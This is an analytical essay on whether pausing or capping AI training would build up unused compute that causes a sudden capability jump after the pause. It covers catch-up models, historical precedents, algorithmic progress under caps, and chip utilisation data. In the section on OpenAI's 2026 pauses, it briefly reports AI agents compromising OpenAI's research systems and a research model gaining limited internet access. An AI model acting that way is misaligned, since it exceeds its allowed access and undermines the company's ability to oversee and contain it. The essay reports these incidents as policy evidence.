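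Controls can also end in stages. The equivalent in AI is to raise a training cap in steps, and the speed of those steps matters a great deal. By the earlier estimate, hardware and spending would allow a run 64 times as large after a fixed cap of three years. If both keep growing at the same rate, the largest possible run will quadruple every year while the cap is rising.

| How often the cap doubles | How long until it no longer restricts anyone |
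|---|---|
| Every month | About 7 months |
| Every three months | 3 years |
| Every six months | Never |

A cap that doubles every six months only keeps pace with the hardware, so the reserve stays 64 times the size of the cap. The government can use up the reserve only by letting training runs grow faster than they would have without a pause. Doubling the cap every three months would give safety researchers three years with steadily stronger models, but the largest run would grow 16-fold each year instead of fourfold.

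Partial controls push activity into whatever remains uncontrolled. Wolf and colleagues describe how, in Russia in January 1992, milk still had a fixed price and was hard to find, while yogurt had a free price and was available. The draft treaty on superintelligence limits post-training separately for the same reason. China is the usual example of gradual reform done well. It began in 1978 by dividing collective farms into small leaseholds, and farm output grew by 8 to 10 per cent a year from 1979 to 1983. But McKinnon (1993), in *Gradual versus Rapid Liberalization in Socialist Economies*, warned that rapid growth in the financial system might not last even in China, and that other socialist countries would need to reform their public finances earlier to avoid inflation. Gradual release allows more time, but governments still have to control the flow throughout.

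The Federal Reserve left the reserves where they were and paid banks to hold them. A government could similarly pay laboratories to use their chips for medical research, safety work or cheap public access to existing models. The Institute for Progress's incentive plan works on this principle. The government would not have to confiscate any chips, and it could raise the payment when laboratories were more tempted to train new models.

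The difficulty is the price, because a laboratory that believes it is close to superintelligence might refuse almost any sum. A bank compares interest with the profit on a loan, so a fraction of a percentage point can change its decision. Dornbusch and Wolf make a related point about governments that offer bonds in exchange for unwanted money, which may have to offer extravagant interest if people don't trust them to pay. Laboratories would also need to believe that the payments would continue and that their rivals had accepted the same terms. The Federal Reserve can create the money it pays to banks, but the government would have to pay laboratories from its budget.

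### Where the comparison breaks down

Money and AI chips differ most obviously in what is lost when the stock is removed. West Germany cancelled more than 90 per cent of bank money, and output rose, because money is useful only for what it buys and the factories were still there. Retiring 90 per cent of the world's AI chips would stop whatever work those chips were doing. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a reserve of hardware shrinks unless someone adds to it, whereas banknotes lose their value only through inflation or a reform.

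A monetary overhang also disappears when people spend it. As Russians rushed to buy things, prices rose and their money bought less. Between December 1991 and July 1992, the country's money supply tripled, but its real value fell by 73 per cent. Nothing similar limits a rush to train models. A laboratory that uses its reserve of chips for one enormous run still has the chips afterwards, and a new model that may help design the next one.

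In one respect, the comparison overstates how sharply hardware use can increase. Velocity has no fixed upper limit, so West Germany's could rise more than a hundredfold, but a chip can't spend more than 100 per cent of its time on training. This limits how much a company can gain by redirecting its chips. A larger jump requires new chips, better algorithms or outside hardware.

Models differ even more from money because they can be copied. A thief who steals a suitcase of banknotes deprives the owner of them and leaves the total unchanged, but after a thief copies a withheld model, both the thief and the developer have it, and each can run as many copies as their chips allow. In that sense, a withheld model is closer to a plate for printing banknotes than to a pile of notes. Holding a model back is therefore only as effective as the developer's security.

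The Federal Reserve could leave hundreds of billions of dollars in the banks partly because it controlled the total and could raise the interest rate whenever lending grew too fast. No institution controls the total amount of AI compute or can quickly make its owners less eager to use it. Chipmakers, cloud companies, laboratories and governments all add to the stock for their own reasons. AI compute is more like the rouble in early 1992, which fifteen newly independent countries shared. Each country's central bank could issue credit in roubles without asking the others. A country that issued more helped its own enterprises, while the resulting inflation spread to all fifteen. Similarly, a laboratory that buys more chips gets a better model, while everyone shares the added risk.

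## Whether stored capacity would turn into a sudden jump

Russian households could start spending their savings as soon as the government freed prices, but a laboratory coming out of a pause can't turn its chips into a better model as directly, because it first has to carry out training runs larger than any it has tried. *Cruxes for overhang*, written by Zach Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts in 2023, describes two simple models of what might happen. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and a laboratory returns to that curve once the pause ends. In the second, progress resumes at the old rate, so a pause of length t sets the laboratory back by t permanently. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

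### The catch-up fraction

Let c be the fraction of the lost progress that laboratories eventually recover. After a pause of t months, they end up (1 − c) × t months behind the old curve. Stein-Perlman's first model has c = 1, the second has c = 0, and values between 0 and 1 cover the cases in between.

How sudden the recovery feels depends on how long it takes. If the rebound lasts r months, laboratories make the r months of progress they would normally make in that time, plus the c × t months they recover. Their speed during the rebound, as a multiple of the normal speed, is therefore

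speed = 1 + (c × t) / r

Suppose a pause lasts 24 months, laboratories recover half of the lost progress, and the rebound takes six months. They would make 18 months of progress in those six months, three times the normal speed, and would remain a year behind where they would have been without the pause. The table gives other values of c for the same pause and rebound.

| Fraction recovered (c) | Progress during the rebound | Speed | Lasting delay |
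|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | Normal | 24 months |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 2 times normal | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 3 times normal | 12 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 5 times normal | None |

If the rebound took two years instead of six months, recovering half of the lost progress would mean a speed of only 1.5 times normal, and few people would call that a jump. Two people can therefore agree on c and still disagree about the danger. The estimate of a 32,000-fold increase in inputs doesn't determine c or the length of the rebound, because it measures what laboratories would have available, not how fast they could use it.

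Gan's model of competing laboratories gives a rough idea of c, if its assumptions hold. In the model, a one-year halt causes a delay of about five months, which implies a c of about 0.57. A three-year halt causes a delay of nearly 22 months, which implies a c of about 0.4. The fraction is lower for the longer halt because the whole journey takes only 18 months at full speed, and a laboratory can't recover more time than that.

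Laboratories also don't have to use all their compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that starts a year late with four times as much compute, so it can follow the original path using an eighth of its compute instead of half. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late, as in Stein-Perlman's second model, and can use the rest of its chips for safety research or customers. A government could aim for this by limiting the share of compute used for capability research when a pause ends. The limit could stay at one eighth because laboratories would continue to have four times as much compute as on the original schedule, but they would have to obey it when they had the most to gain from ignoring it.

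### Skipped training runs

To see how much compute matters by itself, Stein-Perlman asks how good a model would have been if someone had done a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, five years before OpenAI released GPT-4. If the 2018 model would have been nearly as good, a laboratory that suddenly gets five years' worth of extra compute could make most of five years' progress in one jump. If it would have been much worse, the work people did in those five years was essential, and a paused laboratory would still have to do the equivalent.

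Part of that work is practice, as opponents of the overhang argument point out. Stein-Perlman agrees that a 1e28 FLOP training run goes better after a 1e27 FLOP run a year earlier, but doesn't know how much better. At one extreme, a laboratory could turn any amount of money into compute and then into ability. At the other, it would waste almost all the money it spent on a run far larger than any before it.

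Suppose a pause leaves enough unused compute to make training runs a thousand times larger, but engineers will increase the size of a run only tenfold at a time. If each run takes six months, including the time to study the results, reaching the full size takes three runs, or 18 months. At a normal growth rate of fourfold a year, the same increase would take about five years. The rebound would be a little over three times as fast as normal growth, but engineers would still have time to stop after the first or second run.

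A bolder laboratory could skip the intermediate runs and try the thousandfold run immediately. This would be less likely to succeed, and the laboratory might waste six months and a great deal of money. The risk of that loss is the main thing protecting everyone else. If the run did work, the jump would be more dangerous because safety researchers would not have studied any models between the new one and those from before the pause.

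A pause also deprives laboratories of some of the revenue, investment, staff and data that better models bring in, and Stein-Perlman thinks this makes full catch-up even less realistic. Halting only public release would have less effect on what laboratories learn, to the extent that they learn from training models rather than from selling them.

### How a ceiling ends

A limit on training compute that nobody can evade or repeal never leads to a jump, however large the reserve behind it. A jump becomes possible if the limit ends all at once, because every laboratory is then free to use its whole reserve on the same day. This could happen if the government fails to renew the limit before a fixed expiry date, if a condition that ends it automatically is met, or if a court strikes it down. A government might also abandon it in alarm at a foreign rival's progress, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik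 alarmed the United States in 1957.

A ceiling that rises in steps, even to the same level by the same date, lets laboratories carry out the intermediate runs, so engineers get their practice and safety researchers get a new kind of model at each step. Stopping is also easier, because if the third step produces an alarming model, the government only has to leave the ceiling where it is. After an expiry, it would have to impose a new limit on companies that had already started larger runs. Stein-Perlman recommends a gradually rising ceiling, or safety tests for each training run, over a ceiling that expires. The steps have to outpace hardware, as the calculation with a doubling cap showed, or the ceiling will hold laboratories back indefinitely.

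Cheating could also end a ceiling, and it gets easier as the reserve grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. After both have paused for two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because its compute has kept growing while the leader's models have stayed the same. The leader then has less time to notice a secret project and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. In this example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months.

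Those figures depend on invented payoffs and a scenario from the AI Futures Project, so the dates mean little. The direction is more reliable because it depends only on compute continuing to grow during the pause. It also links the size of a reserve to the chance of its sudden release, so a long pause with growing hardware raises both. Halting chip production would remove much of this problem.

### The search for precedents

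Other technologies have also stopped and started again. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for cases in which progress had followed a clear trend, stopped for an outside reason, and then moved rapidly back towards it because an important input had kept improving. He looked at several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production.

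The closest case he found was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large gains came only in 1963. Engines had improved enormously in the meantime, but jet engines were at first only for military aircraft, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A car with a jet engine broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed. The record then stalled again without quite returning to its old trend.

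Two other graphs show a slowdown followed by faster growth, but in both cases the technology itself caused the slowdown. The capacity of optical cables grew, paused and then caught up with its trend. Engineers had improved the cables in generations, most of which needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came later and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators improved slowly when existing designs were nearly exhausted and quickly once physicists had invented new ones. Both cases are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a government stops developers who could have continued.

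Heninger also considered American Prohibition, which banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. He couldn't find usable figures on production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger offers several explanations for the shortage of precedents. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. The people who won the ban are still there when it is due to end, while the industry that opposed it has less money. For example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974. A year later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt. A ban also ends the excitement that brings in investors and students.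 Investors might return quickly, but people who have chosen other careers would take longer to replace. Finally, Heninger expects a pause to reduce demand for AI chips, as the opponents of the overhang argument do.

Heninger also points to how people reason about nuclear power. Safety rules made reactors much more expensive from the late 1960s. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules might make reactors ten times cheaper, which would return them to 1960s costs. They don't predict that reactors would become a million times cheaper, as extending the old downward trend to the present would suggest. Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI would more likely progress at its old rate or more slowly.

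His hundreds of graphs are weaker evidence than they appear, because few of them include a pause that tests the idea properly. A proper test needs a technology that outsiders stopped while its inputs kept improving, and that developers could later pursue without restriction. Even if ten technologies had met these conditions and none had rebounded, that would not rule out rebounds. If a quarter of such pauses led to a rebound, ten in a row without one would still happen about one time in eighteen. Heninger found far fewer than ten, and the clearest of them showed a partial rebound.

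The land speed record is also a poor guide to the size of a rebound in AI. Record-breaking cars were such a small part of the market for jet engines that a pause in building them did not affect engine makers. AI laboratories are among the chip industry's largest customers, so a pause in AI would affect chipmakers, which would make a rebound smaller. But breaking the land speed record cost at most tens of millions of dollars and had little economic or military value. Far more people would hurry to use a reserve of AI chips, which would make a rebound larger.

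Heninger's study is most informative about politics. Sudden and complete repeals are rare, so the full catch-up model probably describes few real pauses. The study can't show how much progress laboratories would make after such a repeal.

### Warships after the naval treaties

One reader of Heninger's study proposed a stronger precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the main naval powers, and aircraft kept improving until the system of limits collapsed in 1936. By the reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. If an escort carrier counts as three-tenths of a large one, the fleet grew from 7.3 carriers to 61.2 by 1945. That was more than an eightfold increase, and Japan had not planned for a war against so many carriers.

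Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They appeared to show a rebound for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him not to trust the figures, because they mixed warships with supply vessels and seemed in places to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger's more important reply was that an industrial country's navy depends mostly on the international situation. The naval writer agreed that America built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have had more than 30 large ones in 1945 if there had been neither the treaties nor the war.

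This reply explains the growth but is not entirely reassuring about AI. An international crisis is one of the most likely reasons governments would abandon a pause, and it would also make them want as much AI as possible. A forecast that leaves out such a crisis could therefore miss the most dangerous case. Prices in Russia also rose because people who were eager to spend were suddenly able to.

The naval case concerns quantity more than quality. America built many ships of a kind it already knew how to build, which is closer to running more copies of an existing AI model than to training a much better one. The naval powers also used some of their idle potential before the treaties ended. American designers got better performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain exploited a loophole, and Italy misreported the weight of its ships. AI developers under a limit on training compute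 would have similar reasons to improve their algorithms.

### Algorithms under a compute cap

Those improvements may not need much compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 innovations used in two openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models they build on. All of them concern pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett used the original research paper to estimate how many operations (FLOP) the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4e19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some needed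 large machines for short tests.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. Limiting developers to either the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" progress in algorithms.

Among innovations whose experiments took significant compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will need about 1e24 FLOP by 2028, a hundredth of a 1e26 FLOP training run. Even then, a pause that stopped only runs above 1e26 FLOP would leave most such research legal, and better algorithms would accumulate while the largest runs were on hold.

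The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether an innovation still helps in a much larger model. They also leave out the private research of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and training after the first stage. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would probably use them more carefully. Barnett counts innovations without measuring how useful each one was, so losing half of them could remove much more or much less than half of the progress.

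How much an algorithmic innovation helps often depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that better algorithms have increased efficiency tens of thousands of times for developers of the largest models, and far less for developers of small ones. Some innovations look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without large machines might overlook them. The paper concludes that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

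This conflicts with Barnett's conclusion less than it seems to. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations that help about equally at every size from those whose benefits grow with compute, and notes that researchers often first find the second kind in small experiments. So an idea can take little compute to discover and still need a huge training run before it helps much.

That combination could make the eventual jump after a pause larger. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models. In the usual one, ability is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by the training compute, T. In the extreme alternative, better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T, so ability can't rise above T × T until compute grows.

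Suppose a cap holds T at 10 while A rises to 40, and T rises to 40 when the cap ends. In the usual model, ability then jumps fourfold, from 400 to 1,600. In the alternative, the cap holds ability at 100, so it jumps sixteenfold to reach 1,600. If the cap also kept researchers from finding some of the better algorithms, so that A reached only 20, the jump in the alternative model would be eightfold. Dependence on scale therefore makes a cap more effective while it lasts and the jump larger when it ends, unless the cap also slows research a great deal.

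Nobody knows how close reality is to either model. Developers may have favoured algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to keep building larger ones, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests. Under a long cap, they might look for algorithms that suit small models instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimates that algorithms help models of every size equally, and leaves testing that assumption to later research.

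A pause in making chips would probably slow progress in algorithms more than a cap on training runs would, because it would also limit the compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect of slower growth in compute, assuming that AI doesn't begin runaway improvement of its own software. In its main illustration, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The dates come from a trend fitted to data up to 2025, so the four-year difference is more useful than either date.

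### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess provides a rare measurement of what better software can do on old hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, reports 10,000 simulated games between Stockfish 8, a much later program, and slowed-down versions of itself. It calculates how fast a computer each version would need, and includes some older programs for comparison.

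Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. At its widest, the gap between old and new programs equaled a little more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish a rating of about 3,000 on a typical 1997 computer, compared with about 2,850 for Kasparov.

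The experiment measures the efficiency gap, since the old computers could do much more than programs of the time got out of them. It supports the possibility that a new algorithm could suddenly make existing chips far more powerful, as Byrnes expects. But programmers needed about two decades to make the actual improvement, and they had faster computers to test their ideas on throughout.

Chess may also be unusually favourable to old hardware. A program based on a neural network, the kind of software behind modern AI, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to play equally well on an old machine. Some neural networks would not fit in an old computer's memory. The author expects many other problems to have similar limits, and gives the example that no algorithm could run a self-driving car on a 1970s games console.

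### Jumps in scores and jumps in ability

Test results can make progress look more sudden than it is. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like tasks, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. Over the same period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, kept rising at its usual 14 to 16 points a year.

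A steady improvement can look like a sudden jump on one measure and a small gain on another. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 0.5 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 60 per cent of the time. The score for whole tasks rises more than a hundredfold when the score for single steps rises by a tenth.

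The software around a model matters too. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The additional 37 points came from using the same model better, not from further training.

Smooth progress on an index is only partly reassuring, because many dangerous tasks take many steps. Breaking into a well-protected computer network may require dozens, and an AI that gets stuck halfway does much less harm than one that finishes. The error rate per step can fall gradually while the ability to finish an attack appears within months. In that case people would see a sudden jump even without a pause or a reserve of unused chips. A pause could make the jump sharper, because researchers would have no models of intermediate reliability from which to see it coming.

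### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 are the closest thing to a real test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued after that, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

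The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access in September. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Neither pause was long enough to show which of Stein-Perlman's models is right. Even if the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, it lasted only 39 days. If the largest runs normally grow fourfold a year, they would have grown by about 16 per cent in that time, and by about 4 per cent during the second pause. At 15 points a year, Epoch AI's index would rise by 1.6 points in 39 days. The ordinary differences between one model and the next would hide whether OpenAI recovered all of that rise or none of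 it.

The pauses also stopped only one company. Rivals kept releasing models, and none had promised to wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its models became too capable for it to control, but dropped the commitment in February. Investors had no reason to expect a long halt, so the pauses can't show whether one would reduce demand for chips.

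The pauses do show how quickly a laboratory can start again when its staff and chips are still in place. In the second pause, the company tested its defences, repaired them and resumed training within 11 days. The first pause ended more gradually. OpenAI checked individual pieces of work before letting them resume, gave priority to safety research, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, after the largest run had restarted. It also needed extra compute for monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute that it monitors. A laboratory that uses part of its reserve for such precautions has less left for a rebound.

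## How much computing hardware is idle

After a pause longer than OpenAI's, the size of the first new training run would depend on how much hardware was ready to use. Companies rarely publish how many of their AI chips are idle, so the evidence comes from sales estimates, rental prices, a survey of cloud customers and remarks by executives.

### Three ways for a chip to be idle

An installed chip can lack power because its data centre is unfinished or has no electricity connection yet. It can have power but no work, such as when a server has no customers overnight. It can also run far below its peak speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In an example of a training run, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 30 per cent of their peak speed, even though the run occupies them day and night.

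People use the word "utilisation" for several measures, which can give very different figures for the same chips. Suppose a company has installed 100 chips. Twenty have no power yet, 16 have power but are idle, and the other 64 run at 30 per cent of their peak. The company could truthfully report its utilisation as 80 per cent (the share of chips with power), 64 per cent (the share of chips working) or about 19 per cent (operations performed as a share of the theoretical maximum).

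Only the 16 chips that have power but no work could start a new job today. The 20 without power may have to wait months for construction. Better software can recover some of the speed lost on the other 64, but never all of it. Moving chips from serving customers to training might add more computing power for training than the 16 idle chips would.

### From spare factories to a shortage

Before 2022, the largest reserve of potential AI computing power was in chip factories. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman 2026) describes an industry that made nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Those chips do the same kind of arithmetic that AI programs need, and factories can easily switch to new designs, so chipmakers could shift to AI quickly once ChatGPT had shown there was a market. Very little of that production went to AI at the time. Epoch AI estimates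 that Nvidia shipped about 226,000 A100s, then its main AI chip, in the second quarter of 2022, which is less than 1 per cent of the graphics chips made in a quarter at Newman's rate.

Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, which is almost certainly too high. Newman also says that capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about 180-fold by May 2026, when the post appeared. A thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. The seven-month figure matches Epoch AI's estimate that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so Newman's graph probably uses Epoch AI's data.

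Those data start from a very low base. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers only from 2024. Its first entry is a single, incomplete quarter of A100 sales, equivalent to about 47,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips. A graph that starts there leaves out all earlier sales, which makes the growth look much larger than it was. Even so, the increase shown is less than a thousandfold, which would have required 47 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at just over 15 million in early 2026.

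Newman's broader account of a shortage doesn't depend on that figure. Demand has exceeded supply since people began to use AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. A software engineer running several agents can use more computing in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Newman reports that rents for H100s had been falling as the chips aged but recently began to rise sharply. Factories are also running out of spare capacity. One analyst Newman cites expects AI to take more than half of the world's output of computer memory in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027.

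Growth in supply has slowed too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate in 2023 at roughly sixfold.

In late 2025 many people worried that AI laboratories were buying far too many chips. By April 2026 the concern had reversed, according to *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026). Several laboratories told Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, that they might have spent too little, either because demand had surprised them or because they had failed to secure enough chips, electricity or data centre space. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew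 at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Anthropic had to limit its customers' usage.

### Colossus 1

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX now owns, had built it to train Grok. It holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 2 per cent of the world total in early 2026, and its cost at $12.9 billion. xAI kept a newer data centre, Colossus 2, for itself.

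Newman says xAI had fallen so far behind that it had no use for Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* says the data centre's mix of chip types made it inefficient for training Grok. Both explanations suggest that the site had spare capacity, but neither includes a figure for how heavily it was used.

Anthropic bought all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and expected to have it within a month. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic said the chips would serve Claude subscribers. During a shortage, a large block of spare hardware doesn't stay spare for long, because a competitor will pay for it. But hardware can change hands just as quickly when a laboratory wants it for training. A company that came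 out of a pause with plenty of money could enlarge its reserve within weeks by renting a rival's chips, provided they were suitable for training.

### The claim that 95 per cent of capacity does nothing

A much-repeated figure seems to contradict all this. Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) found that graphics chips in the systems it examined were only 5 per cent utilised on average. Kubernetes is software that distributes programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Cast AI analysed tens of thousands of clusters that its customers rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the number as 23,000. The data on graphics chips run to April 2026.

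The figure is the share of reserved capacity that customers' programs use. At 5 per cent, customers have reserved about 20 times as much as they use on average. Many firms give each AI model its own chip, which sits idle between bursts of requests, and they reserve enough chips for the busiest hour of the week. They also keep chips they don't need because they fear they won't get them back. Amazon raised its price for reserving one type of Nvidia chip by 15 per cent in January 2026, which made that fear more reasonable.

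Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste. It took its measurements before the organisations switched the software on, so the figure describes firms that were about to buy help with overspending and may have had more waste than most. In the report's press release (Cast AI, 2026), the company's president calls the kind of automation it sells "the only rational response".

The report also uses "utilisation" in more than one sense. It describes a cluster whose utilisation rose from about 100 per cent to between 200 and 300 per cent after several programs began to share each chip. A chip cannot exceed its maximum number of operations, so this figure seems to compare the number of chips that programs requested with the number actually provided. That makes it hardly comparable with the average of 5 per cent.

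TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* applies the 5 per cent figure to OpenAI and other leading companies, claiming that they hoard idle chips. Its author works for io.net, which runs a network for renting out spare chips. Nothing in Cast AI's data supports applying the figure to these companies. The best-used cluster in its report has 136 chips and reaches 49 per cent utilisation, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, by one estimate. A laboratory that turns away paying customers for lack of chips also has a strong reason to use the ones it has.

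Cast AI may still have found real spare capacity outside the laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that, at its last count, the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's total. If a tenth of the world's AI chips were as poorly used as those in Cast AI's sample, the idle capacity among them would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or five times the capacity of Colossus 1. This is possible even though rents are high, because high rents show only that few chips are available to rent, and a firm that rents a chip keeps it off the market even if it barely uses it.

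Those chips are scattered among thousands of firms and many data centres, so nobody could easily combine them for one enormous training run. Using them to run copies of an existing model would be easier, since each copy needs far fewer chips. Any danger they pose would therefore come mainly from a sudden increase in the number of AIs at work.

### Chips that wait for power

Sales figures give a rough idea of how many chips are not yet running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, and notes that they may take longer to come online. The 15 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so running them all at full power would take more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

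Some owners of computing hardware don't have enough capacity. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying he lacked "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings with electricity and cooling ready for chips. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that capacity was his main worry, and listed power and land among the constraints.

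Even a short delay in bringing new chips online leaves a large share of the world's AI compute idle, because the total grows so fast. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have, it was about 80 per cent of its present size three months ago, so a fifth of it has arrived since then. If every chip took three months to come online, that fifth would be idle at any given moment. A one-month delay would leave about 7 per cent idle, and a six-month delay 37 per cent. For comparison, Larsen and Dean assumed in their illustration that 7 per cent of a company's compute was idle for all reasons together.

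This reserve of unconnected chips is large but hard to release suddenly. Its owners are already trying to connect the chips as fast as they can, and lifting a restriction on training would not get the necessary substations built any sooner. The reserve would become more dangerous during a long pause, because the data centers would be completed while the training runs they were meant for remained forbidden.

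Larsen and Dean propose audited accounts of chip use. These would replace much of this guesswork if they recorded chips without power, chips without work and average speed separately, rather than giving only a single figure for utilisation.

### Why chips are a poor thing to store

Chips that a company set aside for a later jump in capability would lose value. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, it keeps 70 per cent after one year, 49 per cent after two and 17 per cent after five. The loss comes partly from wear but mostly from better chips, which do the same work with less electricity.

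A stockpile of chips also becomes a smaller share of the world's supply over time, even if every chip still works. If a company holds a tenth of all AI compute and stops buying while the total grows 2.5-fold a year, its share falls to 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two. Epoch AI finds that, among Nvidia's products alone, older generations make up less than half of cumulative computing power about four years after they are introduced.

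The shortage of 2026 has interrupted the usual decline. People commonly expected AI chips to be useful for three to five years, yet rents for H100s, a 2022 design, have risen. An owner who has kept some in a warehouse since last year might now be able to charge more for them, but storing them would still have been a poor decision because the owner would have lost a year's rent.

If chip factories stop expanding, depreciation limits how much idle hardware can build up during a pause. With constant production and 30 per cent of chips lost each year, losses eventually equal production, and the stock levels off at roughly three years' output. A twenty-year pause would therefore leave about as much hardware as a ten-year one, though the chips would be better. Improvements in algorithms don't wear out, so they can accumulate for as long as people keep finding them.

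### How long new hardware takes

A laboratory that wants more hardware than already exists has to wait for someone to build it. Epoch AI used data up to mid-2025 to estimate how the wait grows with the size of the investment.

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
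| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a project takes. Investors are reluctant to spend hundreds of billions of dollars before they know how well their last investment paid off, and longer projects delay that information. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's spending gave a trillion-dollar stock of chips around 2030, but allowing for longer projects moved the date to about 2035.

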